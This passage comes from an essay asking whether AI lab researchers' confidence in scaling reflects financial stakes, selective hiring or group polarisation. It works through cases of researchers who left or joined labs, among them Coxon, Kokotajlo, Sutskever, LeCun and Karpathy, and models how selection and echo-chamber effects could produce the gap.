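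Most of the best-known people who have changed sides still hold their old shares or have a new business that profits from the opposite view.

| Person | Move | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google, May 2023 | Retired at 75 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI, April 2024 | Risked his OpenAI shares but kept them; runs a forecasting non-profit |
| Ilya Sutskever | Left OpenAI, May 2024 | Founded a lab with less compute; kept a financial interest in OpenAI |
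| Miles Brundage | Left OpenAI, October 2024 | Works on AI policy outside the labs |
| Yann LeCun | Left Meta, late 2025 | Founded a company with a rival approach |
| Andrej Karpathy | Joined Anthropic, May 2026 | Works on pretraining |
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic, September 2026 | No Anthropic shares; still owns OpenAI shares |

### People who left and still expect powerful AI

Coxon comes closest to a clean case. He spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned on 8 September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his first shares would have vested two months later. The company went public at about the time of that vesting date. He told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

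Coxon's expectations did not fall when he left Anthropic. He predicted in his resignation posts that AI systems could soon hack anything and transform any field overnight, and said progress was not slowing. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* ("Chilling AI confession") printed the posts in Turkish. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear privately. The cynical form of the incentive explanation predicts the opposite, that insiders make more modest claims about AI in private. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive who still works at Anthropic, supported Coxon in public and put the risk of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent over the next decade, according to The Standard's *'They're playing with our lives'*.

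Coxon still has a stake through his OpenAI shares, although calling for a pause is unlikely to raise their price. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that some critics see his resignation as part of a plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies. A bigger problem for the test is that he published no data. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he was only repeating in public what researchers tell each other. His statement is good evidence that people in labs are sincere, but outsiders can't use it to check whether they are right. It is also about self-improving AI in general, so it supports broad scaling at most.

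Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition the next month, after Vox reported it, and he kept the shares. In June 2024 he told The New York Times that there was a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2027. By November 2025 he had moved his estimate to around 2030, and in April 2026 he moved it earlier. He seems to have been revising his forecasts in response to public progress. If he had been relying on what he saw inside OpenAI, his forecasts would probably have drifted as that knowledge aged, but they would have been unlikely to move earlier two years after he left.

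Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, made a bet with Gary Marcus two months after leaving. If AI can do eight of ten very hard tasks by the end of 2027, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book or making a Nobel-calibre discovery, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even. He may have accepted poor odds to draw attention to the subject, but he probably wouldn't have offered ten to one unless he expected to win.

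Shortly before he left Google, Hinton changed his mind about how soon AI would be smarter than people. He had long thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more, but in May 2023 he said five to 20 years, "without much confidence". He has often mentioned Google's PaLM model, which could explain why a joke was funny. Google had published examples of this in April 2022, so an outsider could have drawn the same conclusion from them.

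None of the four became much less optimistic when they left, which counts against the cynical form of the incentive explanation. Their cases help less in choosing among the other explanations, because some of the four already held their views when they joined. For example, in March 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo argued in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* that the ideas of 2020 would very probably be enough for transformative AI if developers had a trillion times more compute.

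### Sceptics with companies of their own

Sutskever is the most prominent person to have moved the other way. In March 2023, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he told Dwarkesh Patel that he disputed the claim that next-token prediction could never surpass human performance. In a second interview in November 2025 (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*), he said that models trained at 100 times the present scale would be different, but he did not think everything would be transformed. His main reason was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a worse career than a talented classmate who practises for 100.

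Sutskever's interests changed along with his views. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion. A year before Patel interviewed him, Time magazine remarked that a breakdown of scaling would conveniently put him on more equal terms with his rivals. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that his rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, and that testing a new idea does not require the largest computer. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips. His argument is reasonable, but any founder with less compute than his rivals would have to make it.

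Private information could also explain the change. Sutskever had access to OpenAI's results until May 2024, and by that November he had told Reuters that gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. If unpublished results helped persuade him, they were evidence against naive scaling. But like the labs, he can't show outsiders his reasons. When Patel asked how models might learn as efficiently as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

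He changed his view of how to build advanced AI, but he didn't become a sceptic about it. In the same interview he expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, within five to 20 years.

LeCun now has a similar stake, but it can't have caused his doubts, because he published his plan for an alternative to language models in 2022, while Meta was paying him. He kept criticising language models after Zuckerberg had committed the company to pursuing superintelligence. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that some people at Meta would probably have liked him to stop telling the world that language models were a dead end. His company, AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026, builds on the work he was already doing. Transformer describes its central idea as a model that predicts a compressed summary of what will happen next rather than every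 word or pixel. His scientific reputation was tied to that idea long before he had shares in a company based on it. He had also kept his professorship at New York University, so he depended less on Meta than most employees did.

### People who moved towards the labs

Karpathy has moved in and out of labs for a decade. He was a founding member of OpenAI, left for Tesla in 2017, returned in 2023 and left again in 2024 to start an education company. In October 2025, while outside the labs, he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. The coding tools released over the following weeks impressed him, and in January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from writing most of his code himself to leaving about 80 percent of it to AI agents. In May he joined Anthropic. TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic* reports his explanation that the next few years at the frontier of language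 models would be "especially formative".

His enthusiasm for coding agents therefore came before any stake in Anthropic and rested on products that anyone could buy. That doesn't mean he had adopted the lab leaders' dates for AGI. *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he will build a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, so his new job will involve looking for new methods as well as running old ones at larger scale.

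Two months before he joined, Karpathy described on the No Priors podcast the trade-off of working at a frontier lab, which gives a researcher both private information and incentives. He said that outside a lab, a researcher's judgment starts to drift because she can't see what is coming, but inside one she has a large financial incentive and can't speak entirely freely.

Jared Kaplan came to AI from Johns Hopkins, where he was a theoretical physicist. He has said that when friends told him AI was becoming important, he didn't believe them, since people had been working on it for 50 years. He then worked with OpenAI on the 2020 scaling-law paper and co-founded Anthropic about a year later. He came to believe in scaling after the experiments and before he owned valuable shares. LeCun also came from a university, but 12 years at Facebook, which he joined in 2013, did not make him a believer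 in scaling.

### Whether the belief came before the money

If the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic believed in scaling before they had anything to sell, revenue can't explain how that belief began. The earliest useful document is *Deep Speech 2*, a paper on speech recognition that Dario Amodei and colleagues at Baidu published in December 2015, the month OpenAI was founded. They found that each tenfold increase in training data cut the error rate by about 40 percent. Amodei has since said that he wrote an internal memo at OpenAI in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he claimed that clever techniques matter much less than compute, data and a few other basics. He told Patel in 2026 that he still believes it.

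OpenAI's founders also date their change of mind to 2017. Greg Brockman and several co-founders wrote in March 2024 that they had realised early in 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of compute, and therefore billions of dollars a year. They were defending themselves against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and this account helped to justify setting up a for-profit company. But emails from 2017 that came out through the lawsuit support it. In one, Sutskever told Musk that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI on computers that were too slow. He added that AI progress was no more a "hardware game" than physics is a particle accelerator game. He was saying that AGI requires enough compute, which is a much weaker claim than saying that compute alone would produce it.

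OpenAI sold its first commercial product in June 2020, three years later. The belief also seems to have been unpopular at first. Time quotes Altman as crediting OpenAI's success partly to a "religious level of belief" in scaling that others considered heretical, though he may remember more opposition than there was, as founders often do.

Anthropic's founders had an even clearer record. Four of the seven, including Amodei and Kaplan, co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper. In 2022, before the company had a product, Amodei also wrote a private memo that later appeared in court records. He put the chance that AGI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent on "the current trajectory of AI development", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which quotes a Washington Post report. He was writing to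 colleagues rather than customers, and he could not have feared AGI that much without thinking it likely enough to take seriously.

The belief came before the revenue, so revenue can't be its origin, but founders can have something to gain before their company has revenue. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders were negotiating over who would control a for-profit company and own its shares. In a diary entry from that year, which also came out in the lawsuit, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Anthropic had raised about $700 million from investors by the spring of 2022.

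The claims also grew bolder over time. In 2017 Sutskever called fast computers necessary, in 2020 Kaplan and colleagues expected their curve to flatten eventually, and in 2025 Altman wrote that spending arbitrary amounts of money would keep producing gains. By then the companies had far more at stake, but there was also far more evidence, so the dates can't show which made the claims bolder.

### How selection could produce the gap

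Selection could create most of the gap without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 27 percent of 10,000 researchers think existing methods can produce AGI, the share Field found. If one in ten of these believers joins a lab, but only one in a hundred of the doubters does, the labs employ 270 believers and 73 doubters, so 79 percent of their researchers are believers. Among those who stayed outside, the share falls only from 27 to 25 percent. If 80 percent of the believers and half of the doubters are still at the labs a few years later, the believers' share rises to about 86 percent.

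Nobody has measured how much more likely believers are to join, so the factor of ten is only an illustration, but it is not absurd. A researcher who thinks language models are a dead end has little reason to spend her career training them, whatever the pay. Selection this strong would have a far larger effect than the kind of bias that industry funding produces in medicine, which would have raised the 27 percent to about 36.

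Anthropic's hiring shows how the sorting can work. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. In Field's survey, safety researchers agreed much more than academics did that existing methods can produce AGI, so a company that recruits among them will employ more people who believe this, even if it never asks about scaling. Anthropic also gave applicants a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. Slashdot quotes a hiring manager who described it to an unsuccessful candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Before he worked at a lab, Coxon had spent several years among London's rationalists, who have long discussed superintelligence.

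Self-selection also happens when people leave. Jerry Tworek, who helped lead OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do there. Each such departure removes someone who might have argued for a different approach, so the people who remain agree with each other slightly more.

But selection can't explain where the first believers got their ideas. Amodei and Kaplan formed theirs from experiments, some of them unpublished at the time. Selection also matters less at a company that has grown quickly. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, many of whom joined a famous and valuable company rather than a small group with unusual beliefs. In October 2026, 58 percent of its staff expected Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027, according to thezvi's *AI #191*. Thezvi, who works for no lab, thinks the figure should have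 been above 95 percent, so some outsiders are more optimistic than many of Anthropic's employees.

### Working among people who agree

When like-minded people work together, they can push each other toward more extreme views. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss three political questions in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards the liberals had mostly become more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their anonymous answers, and members of the same group disagreed less.

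One cause may be that people count the same evidence several times. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 25 percent chance that scaling will be sufficient, and then sees a result that is twice as likely if scaling is sufficient as if it isn't. She should raise her estimate to 40 percent. Now suppose three competent, honest colleagues who looked at the same chart tell her that they find the result convincing. If she treats each opinion as a separate result of equal strength, she will raise her estimate to 84 percent.

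The Washington Post's reporting, as quoted by Slashdot, suggests that Anthropic offers good conditions for this. According to the Post, Amodei's essays, memos and twice-monthly talks have established beliefs that the company treats as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans. Sutskever made a related complaint about the whole industry, telling Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" until everyone was doing the same thing. If few people in the labs try anything else, few of them will see results that might make them doubt scaling.

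Academics also spend their days with people who agree with them, and the same process could make them more sceptical than their evidence warrants. If both groups have moved away from the middle, an outsider cannot tell from the size of the gap between them which has moved further.

### What the famous cases leave out

The reasons people give for leaving largely determine what they say about AI afterwards. Someone who resigns because AI might kill everyone must expect it to be powerful. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed, which is a severe criticism but not a doubt about its technology. People who found companies to replace language models, on the other hand, must think those models will fall short. It is therefore only weak evidence about how leaving changes people's views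 that the first group expects powerful AI and the second is sceptical.

People who leave an AI company can also replace their old stake in AI progress with a new one. Leopold Aschenbrenner remained very optimistic after OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, but he soon started an investment fund that profits if the AI boom continues. Kokotajlo's non-profit gets more attention if AGI is near.

Legal agreements restrict what former employees can say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and threatened to take away the shares of those who refused. An employee who thought progress was slower than the company claimed had a strong reason to keep quiet. The former Anthropic staff who spoke to The Washington Post stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Even a former employee who is free to give an opinion usually can't publish the results behind it,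 so outsiders can't check whether her confidence is justified.

The seven people in the table are also far better known than most of those who leave. A researcher who moves to a bank or a hospital for shorter hours has no company to promote or warning to give, so her forecasts would be a better test of how having a stake in the outcome affects belief. Journalists rarely ask for forecasts from people like her.
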